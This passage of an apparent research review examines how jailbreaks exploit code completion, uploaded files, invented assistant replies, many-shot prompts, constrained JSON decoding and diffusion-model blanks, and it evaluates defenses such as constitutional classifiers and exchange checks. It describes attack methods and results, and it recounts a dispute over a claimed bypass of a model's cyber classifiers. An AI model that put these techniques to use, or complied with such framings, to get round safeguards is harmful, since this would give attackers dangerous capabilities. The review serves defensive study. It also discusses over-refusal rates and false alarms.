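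log P(m | p, s) = Σₜ log P(mₜ | p, s, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is the passage's t-th token. The best possible answer is whatever the original programmer wrote. If the file is a harmful program, that may be the harmful part, and public code does include such files. The test set that Ouyang and colleagues used began with malicious code from 392 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. An apology in the middle of a function, by contrast, almost never occurs in real files and would usually stop the program from running.

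Text after the gap also limits the model in a way that a prefill does not. If later lines use the missing function's result, only a function that produces such a result will fit.

Chat models also receive safety training, which can teach them to decline to finish the file. The studies of harmful completion below do not compare models with and without fill-in-the-middle training, so its effect on harmful completion is unknown.

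### Refusals that carry over poorly to code

The most common explanation is that models learn to refuse mainly from conversational requests, and this habit carries over only partly to code. A direct test is to ask for an explanation of something harmful, then for working code that does it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets, reports results from such a test on 13 programming models. They refused nearly all the requests for explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, so poor transfer is common but not inevitable. The benchmark behind these figures is unpublished. Many other tests cannot settle the question because they mix both kinds of request and report a single refusal rate, as *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out.

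Ouyang and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their plain requests named the harmful purpose in the instruction, while their indirect requests kept the instruction harmless and put the purpose elsewhere in the prompt. They counted how often the model did not refuse and, as a stricter measure, how often its code matched the harmful description.

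| Task | Plain: not refused | Plain: code matched | Indirect: not refused | Indirect: code matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description (182 cases) | 49.4% | 42.6% | 79.1% | 64.8% |
| Complete a function (36 cases) | 75.4% | 64.3% | 92.1% | 82.9% |

The stricter count is the better guide, because some models agreed to help and then returned an empty function. On both counts, moving the purpose out of the instruction raised the success rate. Plainly harmful requests also succeeded far more often when the task was to complete a function. GPT-4 refused 64% of plainly harmful requests for a whole program, but only 17% of such requests for a function body. The two tasks used different cases, so the form of the task may not explain the whole difference.

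The test included few completion cases. Across the seven models, the difference between 75% and 92% amounts to 42 responses, and for one model, CodeLlama, the indirect requests did not change the number of refusals. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models tested, also labeled the responses. Two of the researchers checked 91 of its stricter judgments and agreed with 94.5% of them. Neither count required the code to run.

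### Purpose in names and comments

Code contains a lot of ordinary language. Programmers name functions after what they do and explain them in comments, and a model relies on both to complete the program. A user can therefore spread the harmful purpose across the names and comments while only instructing the model to finish the code.

Liang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *CodeMimicry*, tested unfinished programs on eight models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the chat version of GPT-5. They made up to five attempts per request, revising the code after each failure, and used another model to score the replies for harm. They succeeded on 75.5% of requests from the AdvBench collection at the first attempt, and on 96.25% within five. The average success rate was similar on a second collection, HarmBench, but about a quarter of those requests failed on Claude Sonnet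 4.

Filtering out comments substantially lowered the success rate. This supports the idea that comments convey much of the code's purpose, and suggests that a filter could find evidence of harm by reading the whole file. But removing comments from every upload would make the model less useful to honest programmers, who also use them to tell it what they want.

The unfinished code was only part of the reason for the high success rate. Against GPT-4o, the full requests succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the code with a bare request to complete it and 36% for the code alone. More than half of the successes therefore depended on the wording around the code, so the headline figure overstates the danger of a neutral request to finish a file.

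Liang and colleagues also examined the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. From the middle layers onward, harmful requests that the model refused differed clearly from harmless code, while those it completed resembled harmless code. Shifting the hidden states toward the refused group produced more refusals, and shifting them the other way made the model complete requests it had refused.

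The shifts show that this difference influences the reply, but not that the model failed to recognize the harm. Liang and colleagues sorted the requests by outcome and read the hidden state at the last token before the reply, where a model about to refuse should differ from one about to comply. In Kwon's prefill experiments, by contrast, a separately trained probe found a strong signal of harm in requests that the model went on to answer. Such a probe would be a better test of whether the model fails to recognize harmful code.

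### Steps that look ordinary on their own

A third explanation is that a fragment can look harmless until someone joins it to the rest. This matters more now that coding assistants work through long tasks, editing files and running programs.

Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into a code editor, with two models from Anthropic and two from Google. They gave each model 204 harmful requests, 78 of them about programming. They tried typing the requests into the chat, placing them in a data file and asking for a single code edit. Each method produced 8 harmful answers out of 816. In a longer development session, all 816 answers were harmful.

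Kumar and Maple scored these answers more strictly than Ouyang and colleagues scored theirs. An answer counted only if it was specific and usable and did what the request asked. Two experts judged each answer without knowing which model had written it. But the experts received only answers from the long sessions and judged every one harmful, so their perfect agreement is weak evidence that they would have recognized a harmless answer. The study also covered only one assistant and one fixed script, between April and June 2026.

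Splitting up the task explains only part of this result. The harmful requests were in plain text within the session, and the models refused nearly all similar edits when they were requested on their own. The main difference was the earlier work in the session. Kumar and Maple suggest that refusing at that point resembles a failure to finish the job. Harmful text first appeared after about six exchanges, but they did not look for the shortest session that would work. A direct test of the third explanation would need steps that are each harmless on their own.

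When given the 78 programming requests as single edits, the four models complied in only 8 of 312 cases, whereas in the older studies, models from 2023 and 2024 completed most of the plainly harmful functions. The tasks differed, but newer models appear to be much better at refusing openly harmful requests in code, although in this study they were weaker in longer sessions.

### Vulnerable code that needs repair

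The requests in these studies were for something harmful. Security work is often harder to judge, because the same output can help defenders or attackers. A company might upload a faulty program for repair, and an intruder might upload the same program with the same instruction. The model has to find the fault to repair it, so anyone who compares the file before and after can see where the fault was and attack unrepaired copies.

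Whether the request is acceptable depends on whether the user has permission to look for weaknesses in this program. A filter lacks that information even when it reads both the instruction and the file, just as it lacks information about consent when a user asks to edit a photograph.

A rule against working on vulnerable code would therefore stop a lot of legitimate repair, which models do well. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), the best model fixed 90% of the flawed samples when given a neutral instruction to repair them. Some fixes were incomplete, which is a reason to test each one. The most convincing test is often a *proof of concept*, a program that demonstrates the attack the repair should prevent.

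### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, a commercial model went offline because of a disagreement over this kind of request. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way around them.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centered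 on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a public post summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that the method got past the guardrails between the public model and Mythos's full cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He considered any bypass that gave access to a cyberweapon serious. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos (*How Amazon and the White House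 ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The method had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

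Moussouris said there was no bypass, since defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that fixing security bugs is ordinary work for a coding model.

The administration was mainly concerned that a safeguard had failed, while Anthropic stressed how little the user had gained. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, compares the administration's argument to worrying about a bear that has left its cage, even if it has only eaten some flowers. Mowshowitz thinks nothing went wrong here, but proposes taking real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, then trying to exploit it through Fable with Amazon's method. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it does not show what the method could do with harder code.

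Whether the method counts as a bypass depends partly on whether the first refusal was right. Fable refused one instruction and accepted another, although both would reveal much the same flaws in the same file. Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method only got requests within this margin through. By that account, the researchers did get around a restriction, but the work it had blocked was routine and defensive.

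The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that this leaves defenders with a weaker model, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos.

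Anthropic changed its safeguards again in September, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That reduces the burden on programmers, but the figure alone does not show whether the safeguards became more accurate or just more permissive.

### Defenses for code

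Liang and colleagues tried several existing defenses against their own attack, which succeeded about 90% of the time without them.

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, or a filter for improbable text | 76% to 100% |
| SafeChain, which trains safer reasoning | 94% |
| Extra training on examples of the attack | 62% |
| Safepath, which trains safer reasoning from its first words | 42% |
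| Representation Bending, which alters hidden states | 38% |
| Circuit Breaker, which alters hidden states | 8% |
| SelfDefend, in which a second model checks the request | 4% to 14% |

Most attacks still worked after extra training, but the drop to 62% gives some support to the idea that models lack examples of harmful code requests. SelfDefend's result suggests that a suitable checker could find enough evidence of harm in the requests themselves. These figures cover only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate requests each defense would block.

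*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for safer programming. The model first learned, from examples that had passed automatic checks, to list the relevant safety rules before answering. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for safe and useful answers. An analyzer checked its code for security faults, another model judged whether the answer assisted an attack, and tests in an isolated environment checked whether ordinary programs worked. In secure-coding tasks, refusals to write code earned only part of the reward, because the model had learned to avoid security faults by writing no code.

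The resulting model, PurpCode-32B, was safer than OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on the cybersecurity tests that Liu and colleagues ran. The training also reduced over-refusal and preserved the model's programming ability. But the method covers only Python, and its analyzer, which has 131 documented kinds of check, can miss some faults. The method is also partly meant to stop models from writing insecure code for honest users, which is a different problem from models helping attackers.

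Another approach is to review the whole change to a program, so the reviewer sees the fragments together. *SWE-Duel* (2026) tested this by having models hide defects in plausible changes to real projects. The strongest attacker succeeded 27.3% of the time against leading models acting as reviewers. A similar test, *CyberDual* (2026), does not measure how often reviewers reject harmless changes, and reviewers can get credit for removing a fault even if they delete a useful feature with it.

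Reviewers in these tests look for something the project's owner would not want. A user who asks for ransomware wants what the finished program does, so a reviewer who checks only for defects might approve it. Kumar and Maple recommend that safeguards inspect the files an assistant writes and follow the whole session instead of judging each message separately. They did not measure how well this works, and they consider doing it without obstructing legitimate security research an open problem.

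A provider can also run the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it cannot damage other systems. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), one model writes small attacks on the new code, and a checker examines what happens when they run. The coding model then repairs any faults the attacks expose, for up to five rounds. Running the code gives firmer evidence than reading it, but each round takes more computation and time.

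Running the code in a sandbox could expose a program that locks files as soon as it starts. It would be less useful for a fragment that cannot run yet, or for a program that waits for a particular date or computer. A proof of concept for a security flaw also behaves the same way whether its user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it.

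## How do uploaded documents, invented conversations and templates steer a model?

A service must convert a PDF into text or pictures before a language model can read it. A safety filter may check the original file, the converted version or only what the user typed.

### From file to context

OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for developers, describes how the company's service prepares each type of file.

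| File | What reaches the model |
|---|---|
| PDF | Extracted text and page images, if the model can process pictures |
| Word document, presentation, plain text or code | Extracted text only, without embedded pictures or charts |
| Spreadsheet | Up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, with a summary written by a model |

Claude receives PDFs in much the same form. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the service turns every page into an image and supplies the page's text alongside it.

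The converted file then becomes part of the user's message. Both companies' formats keep the typed words and the file as separate items, so a filter can easily read one without the other, while the model processes both. A filter that reads only "follow the attached plan" misses the file's contents, as does one that reads only "finish this file".

A filter that checks an uploaded file needs to check the version that the model receives. A sentence inside a picture on a PDF page may be missing from the extracted text but legible in the page image, so a filter that checks only the text could miss it. OpenAI's service drops the pictures from Word documents, so a filter that blocked a Word document because of a picture would be blocking it over something that could not affect the reply.

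The Claude app processes text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages but only the text in longer ones, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?*. When a document is too long for the model in ChatGPT Enterprise to process at once, the model may write a search phrase based on the user's prompt and get matching passages from an index, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. A filter that checks only those passages misses the rest of the document, while one that runs at upload can read all of it but may not yet have the user's question.

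Neither company's developer guide describes what its safety filters read. These are places where a gap could occur, not known faults.

### Few direct tests

Few published tests appear to compare a harmful request typed in a message with the same request in a file. In Kumar and Maple's study of GitHub Copilot, moving a request from the chat into a data file had no effect by itself. This result may not hold for a chat service that converts a PDF.

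More of the research on documents concerns prompt injection, where the instructions are in a file that a stranger wrote. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) points out that many services join their own instructions, the user's question and the document's text into a single prompt without strict boundaries. The model then has little information for telling which sentences came from the user.

### Whose instructions count

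OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this the chain of command, in which each instruction has a level of authority that determines which one the model follows when instructions conflict. The 2025 *Model Spec* gives quoted text and file attachments no authority by default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article that ends with a request to search the user's email for private data and forward it. The model should help with the article and ask whether the user wants the search. OpenAI's IH-Challenge training method teaches models to prioritize trusted instructions, partly to resist prompt injection.

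This protects users from strangers, but it helps less when the user wrote the file. The *Model Spec* lets users give a file authority by asking the model to follow it, and ordinary work depends on this. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature, for example, normally expects it to follow the guidelines in a project file. Once the user has given a file authority, the model must judge a harmful request inside it as if the user had typed it, and the ranking of sources doesn't help the model make that judgment.

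The ranking is even less relevant to a file without instructions, such as the half-written ransomware or a manual with one step missing. The *Model Spec*'s content rules apply to these files. They forbid giving detailed steps for making weapons or causing other serious harm, even for informational or historical purposes, but allow some requests to transform restricted material that the user supplied. This exception never covers sexual content involving minors.

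The exception probably exists because a translation or summary gives users little they did not already have, while a step missing from the document is new to them. To allow the translation but not the missing step, a safeguard has to compare the reply with the document.

Mowshowitz found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" in the October 2026 version.

### Hundreds of invented examples

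A user can also supply an invented transcript in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study from Anthropic, put hundreds of these invented exchanges into a single prompt. The method relies on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Given enough examples of compliance, the model continues the pattern when it reaches a new request.

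Anil and colleagues measured how the probability of a complying reply h depends on the number of examples, n. They found a power law, which in its simplest form is

−log P(h | n) ≈ C · n^(−α)

where C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. The left side is zero when the model is certain to give the reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. With made-up values of C = 8 and α = 0.5, each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the left side.

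| Examples | −log P | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

A curve like this has no threshold below which a prompt is safe. Limiting prompt length lowers the risk, but newer models accept much longer prompts because customers want them. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and notes that it can be used to predict how a model would respond if it could accept more examples.

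A model that ignored patterns in its input would resist these attacks, but it would also lose the benefits of in-context learning for legitimate work. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites studies in which performance on ordinary tasks kept improving as the context grew to as many as 2,000 examples or a million tokens.

*PANDAS* (2025) later tested a stronger version of the attack on five smaller open-weight models and found that more examples did not consistently raise the success rate. With 64 examples, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was above 60% on all three sets of requests. The paper suggests that models of this size may make poorer use of long inputs, or that developers may have trained them against attacks with a particular number of examples.

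This does not necessarily contradict the power law, which the 2025 replication found in a model of the same family and size. The power law describes the probability of a given reply, while a success rate counts replies that a grader judged harmful. The probability can rise smoothly while the success rate moves up and down.

### One invented reply can be enough

Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) obtained harmful answers with far less material. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, they inserted a single invented reply in which the assistant appeared willing to discuss a forbidden subject. They tried 11 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and checked the outputs by hand. Every model they tested except Llama 2, which resisted every task, produced restricted content. These included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Most of the successful tasks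 worked on the first attempt.

The tasks ranged in seriousness from a recipe for the poison ricin to a profane rant about inflation. Russinovich and Salem report no results for the same tasks without the invented reply, and some models might have written the rant anyway. Their results show that the weakness was widespread in early 2025, but not how much of the harmful output the invented reply caused.

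A filter that reads only the user's latest message can miss this method, because that message may contain only agreement. The harmful subject is in the invented reply, so the filter has to read the whole conversation.

*Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) attributes the weakness to training. The assistant's messages in training examples are by definition correct, so models get little training in doubting them and treat the history they receive as a true record. The paper infers this from what training leaves out rather than measuring it, and the claim is too strong for some recent models. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes noticed when they had inserted words into its replies.

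Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, the assistant's earlier messages have no authority and should not change how the model interprets higher-ranking rules. But an invented reply can also steer the model by giving it text to continue, as a prefill does. Ranking instructions does not directly change the model's tendency to continue that text.

### How much the assistant label adds

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) separated the effect of the content from the effect of the labels that mark who wrote each message. It tested each harmful request in three forms: alone, after an invented conversation with separate user and assistant messages, and with the same conversation flattened into one user message. On every model tested, the separate messages worked best, followed by the flattened version and then the request alone.

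The assistant label therefore makes an invented conversation more effective, but the content has a large effect even without the label. Users of an ordinary chat product cannot write the assistant's messages, but they can paste a transcript into their own messages. A service that verifies every assistant message would still accept that transcript.

### Histories on the server and on the user's side

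Attackers can insert invented replies into a conversation because many services keep no record of it and rely on the developer's software to resend it. Providers chose this design because it is simple to run at scale.

Other products store the conversation on the provider's servers. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a blog post on the same research, gives Copilot and ChatGPT as examples and describes them as not susceptible to the attack. This is correct for invented assistant messages, which users of those products cannot insert, but it does not cover a pasted transcript.

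A stored history can also contain text that neither the user nor the model wrote. ChatGPT lets users connect outside apps, and *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) found in tests up to May 2026 that an app could add text to the conversation that other apps share. One test used a tourist-attractions app to try to make a hotel app search in Osaka when the user wanted Tokyo. This is a form of prompt injection because the attack targets the user, but it shows that a history can contain untrustworthy text even when it is stored on a server.

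Russinovich and Salem suggest *cryptographic signatures* as a cheaper alternative to storing every conversation. The provider uses a secret key to compute a short code from the conversation and sends the code back with the reply. On the next request, the provider checks that the code still matches the conversation. Someone who has changed the history cannot produce a valid new code without the key. Anthropic's 2026 check on thinking blocks similarly detects some changes to earlier messages.

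A strict signature check would also reject legitimate conversation histories, such as those with sample replies that a developer wrote to show the model what style to use. For open-weight models, Russinovich and Salem propose building the check into the model so that it rejects unsigned conversations. They acknowledge that this would require changing how the model processes input. The check would also be hard to enforce against someone who can alter the model's parameters.

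Microsoft also recommends filtering the input and output. These filters do not depend on where the conversation history is stored, and if they check the full conversation, they can detect the harmful subject in an invented reply.

### Output formats that leave no room to refuse

Structured outputs also limit which words a model may produce. The developer writes a *schema*, which lists the fields the answer must contain and the values each may take. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) identifies JSON Schema as a key language for writing schemas, and commercial providers such as OpenAI accept it.

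Services enforce a schema through *constrained decoding*. Before the model draws each token, the software works out the set A of tokens that would keep the answer valid and removes all the others. As *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) explains, this guarantees that the output matches the schema. The probability of a token v becomes

P′(v) = P(v) / Σᵤ P(u) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over the tokens in A. Imagine that a model gives 99% of the probability to words that begin a refusal, 0.8% to one permitted answer and 0.2% to another. If the schema allows only the two answers, their probabilities become 80% and 20%, and the refusal becomes impossible. After a prefill, by contrast, a model can still refuse at its first free token.

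How serious this is depends on the schema. A free-text field lets the model refuse, but a list of fixed values may not. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) demonstrated attacks that use the schema to force harmful text into the reply, which the model then continues. These attacks got past both trained refusal and separate filters. The paper concludes that safety training alone cannot solve the problem, because the software overrides the model's choice of words, and that existing defenses check the prompt almost exclusively.

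The schema is text that the developer sends to the service, so an input filter can read it together with the prompt. A service can also let the model leave the required format to refuse, if the developer's program can handle such a reply. *JSONSchemaBench* found that constrained decoding can speed up generation by 50%, so removing it could slow generation.

### Texts with blanks

*Diffusion language models* start with a row of masked positions, or blanks to be filled, instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the model predicts words for many blanks at once, using the text on both sides. It keeps its highest-confidence predictions and leaves the rest blank for the next step. *MaskForge* (2026) names Mercury, Seed Diffusion and Gemini Diffusion as commercial systems of this kind and notes that they can generate text much faster than conventional models.

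A user can give such a model a text with blanks to fill in. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) rewrote harmful requests in this form and found that the models filled the blanks with harmful content instead of refusing.

A conventional chat model given a form with blanks writes its reply from the beginning, so it can refuse before filling in anything. When a diffusion model fills the blanks directly, the form's existing words may already occupy the place where a refusal would normally start. An apology in a later blank would not fit the words after it. The model also fills many blanks at once, which defeats safeguards that depend on text appearing in order.

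Several defenses change how the model fills the blanks. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that always keeping the most confident predictions can favor harmful text. Their defense adds some randomness to this choice, which is especially useful when the most confident words are harmful. It then uses the model's internal signals to find and repair risky blocks. Without new training, it cut the attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across six attack methods and four models.

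Other defenses retrain the model. *MaskForge* describes two of these, A2D and MOSA. A2D extends safety training to every order in which a model might fill in the blanks. MOSA concentrates on words in the middle of the reply because these were found to matter most for safety. In conventional models, safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a method designed for those models may protect the wrong part of a diffusion model's reply.

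Detection is another option. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) attacked three safety-trained open-weight diffusion models, using the fact that such models normally do not change a position once they have filled it. It also proposed a detector that looks for supplied opening words during the filling steps. In its own test, the detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. That result does not show how well the detector would work against attacks designed to avoid it.

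## What does a check on the finished output catch, and what does it miss?

Many of the failures described so far happen because a filter checks only one part of a request while the model uses all of it. An output check examines what the model produces instead, so it can flag a complete piece of ransomware even if the instruction was only "finish this file". But an output viewed on its own can be as ambiguous as an instruction.

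### One program and one photograph

Suppose a user uploads ransomware that is missing its file-encryption function and writes "finish this". The model returns only that function. Another user uploads a photograph of a stranger in a winter coat and asks an AI image editor to put her in swimwear.

The table compares four designs on these two requests. The last is a *predictive check*, which estimates the result before the model generates it.

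| Check | What it reads | Unfinished ransomware | Photograph of a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Instruction and artifact | The file reveals its purpose | An ordinary photograph and a mild instruction |
| Output-only check | Result | An encryption function that backup software might also contain | A woman in swimwear, as in many holiday pictures |
| Exchange check | Instruction, artifact and result | The function and the program it completes | The same woman with less clothing than before |
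| Predictive check | Instruction and artifact, to estimate the result | Can stop the request before any code exists, if the estimate is right | Can foresee the change of clothing |

Suppose one user asks a model to finish a backup tool, another asks it to finish ransomware, and both receive the same code. An output-only check must give both the same answer because it is a function g(y) of the output y alone. A filter on instructions fails on "finish this file" for the same reason, since it doesn't receive the file either. An exchange check also receives the two unfinished programs, which differ, so it could distinguish the requests.

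None of the four designs can establish whether the woman agreed to the edit, which was also the missing fact in the Grok case. They also can't establish who made a picture. Once an editor removes a watermark, the finished picture looks like one that never had a watermark. Comparing it with the upload shows that the mark is gone, but not whether the user is the photographer who put it there.

The model computes its output from the instruction and the artifact, so a filter that reads both could in principle predict what the model is likely to produce. But the filter would have to repeat much of the model's computation, and it still could not determine which of several possible outputs the model would generate. Checking the finished output avoids both problems. A predictive check has both, but it can stop a request before the provider pays to generate anything, which matters most for video.

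### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reads the input and the other reads only the output. They are named after a *constitution*, a list written in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals.

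The researchers generated most of the training examples from these rules. A model without safety training wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. The researchers also translated and rephrased the examples and added known attack methods. They included harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers would learn what not to flag. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

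Chat services display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a check that waits for the last word comes too late. After every token, the output classifier therefore estimates

P(the complete reply is harmful | t₁, …, tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the reply. Early in training, each position's estimate counts separately. Later, the training gradually shifts to the highest estimate up to that point, because the service cannot undo a decision to stop.

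Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, none of which obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When the answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

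The test also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. After the output classifier flagged a reply, the service could still send up to 128 more tokens. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend testing the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

Later, the researchers reran a sample of the testers' prompts with different layers in place. With safety training alone, about 14% succeeded. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction, but it processed the whole prompt, including any artifact. The 14% is unusually low for a model without classifiers, probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

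Partial success may not much help someone attempting a long technical process. Sharma and colleagues model an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. An attacker who can retry a step will do better.

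The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The people in the bounty program never attacked this version, so their results do not show that a system this permissive can withstand determined attackers.

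### Adding the request to the output check

Anthropic's next version replaced the two classifiers with an exchange check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long harmless text, such as a codebase, and had the model put them together. Others had the model write its answer in harmless-sounding substitute terms, which the output classifier could not interpret because it had not received the conversation that explained them.

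The exchange check runs first on the prompt, then repeatedly on the prompt and the growing reply together. The researchers did no special training for it and gave their input classifier the reply as well as the prompt. Scattered requests became easier to detect once the model began to reassemble them.

The table compares the tested systems. An attack counted as "serious" if it got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

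| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts by testers | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange check | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange check in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Per attempt, testers found serious attacks on the exchange check about half as often as on the older design, but the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up about four serious attacks, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five. The exchange check also took testers longer to beat. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while only one attack on the exchange check did so, after 100 hours.

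No tester in the program found a method that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using considerable effort and automated tools. About 1,700 hours of testing on the final system turned up no universal jailbreak. Given the outside experts' success, that result is better evidence that an attack takes effort than that it is impossible.

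Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that the final system refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The exchange check does not account for most of that drop, since even the older design refused only 0.073% in the new comparison, where its thresholds were set for a low refusal rate. The 0.05% figure, from a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, includes correct refusals and does not measure how many harmful exchanges got through.

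### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate check will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its check catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The check catches 95 harmful requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8.7% of the requests it flags are harmful.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the check catches and a its false-alarm rate, then

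share of flagged requests that are harmful = cπ / [cπ + a(1 − π)]

Catching 99% of harmful outputs instead of 95% raises the share of flags that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises it to 49%. A provider that wants to suspend accounts or call in human reviewers therefore has good reason to reduce false alarms first.

The same arithmetic helps to interpret Anthropic's trial, where a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. The true share of harmful requests is unknown, but if it were 100 in a million, 400 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes even if the system caught every harmful request.

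Checking in two stages can reduce both false alarms and compute. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a simple first check flags 99 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. A more careful second check then examines only these roughly 50,000 requests. It confirms 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others, or about 100, so nearly half of the final alarms are correct. If the second check uses 20 times as much compute per request as the first, the two stages together use about a tenth of the compute needed to run the second check on everything.

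These invented figures assume that the second check does well on the harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged. If both checks make the same mistakes, the second corrects little. The second also never receives anything that the first misses, so the first has to be sensitive, even if that causes many false alarms.

In Anthropic's first two-stage system, the smaller classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange check. A newer classifier in the second stage accounted for a factor of three by itself, so the two-stage arrangement contributed less than a factor of two.

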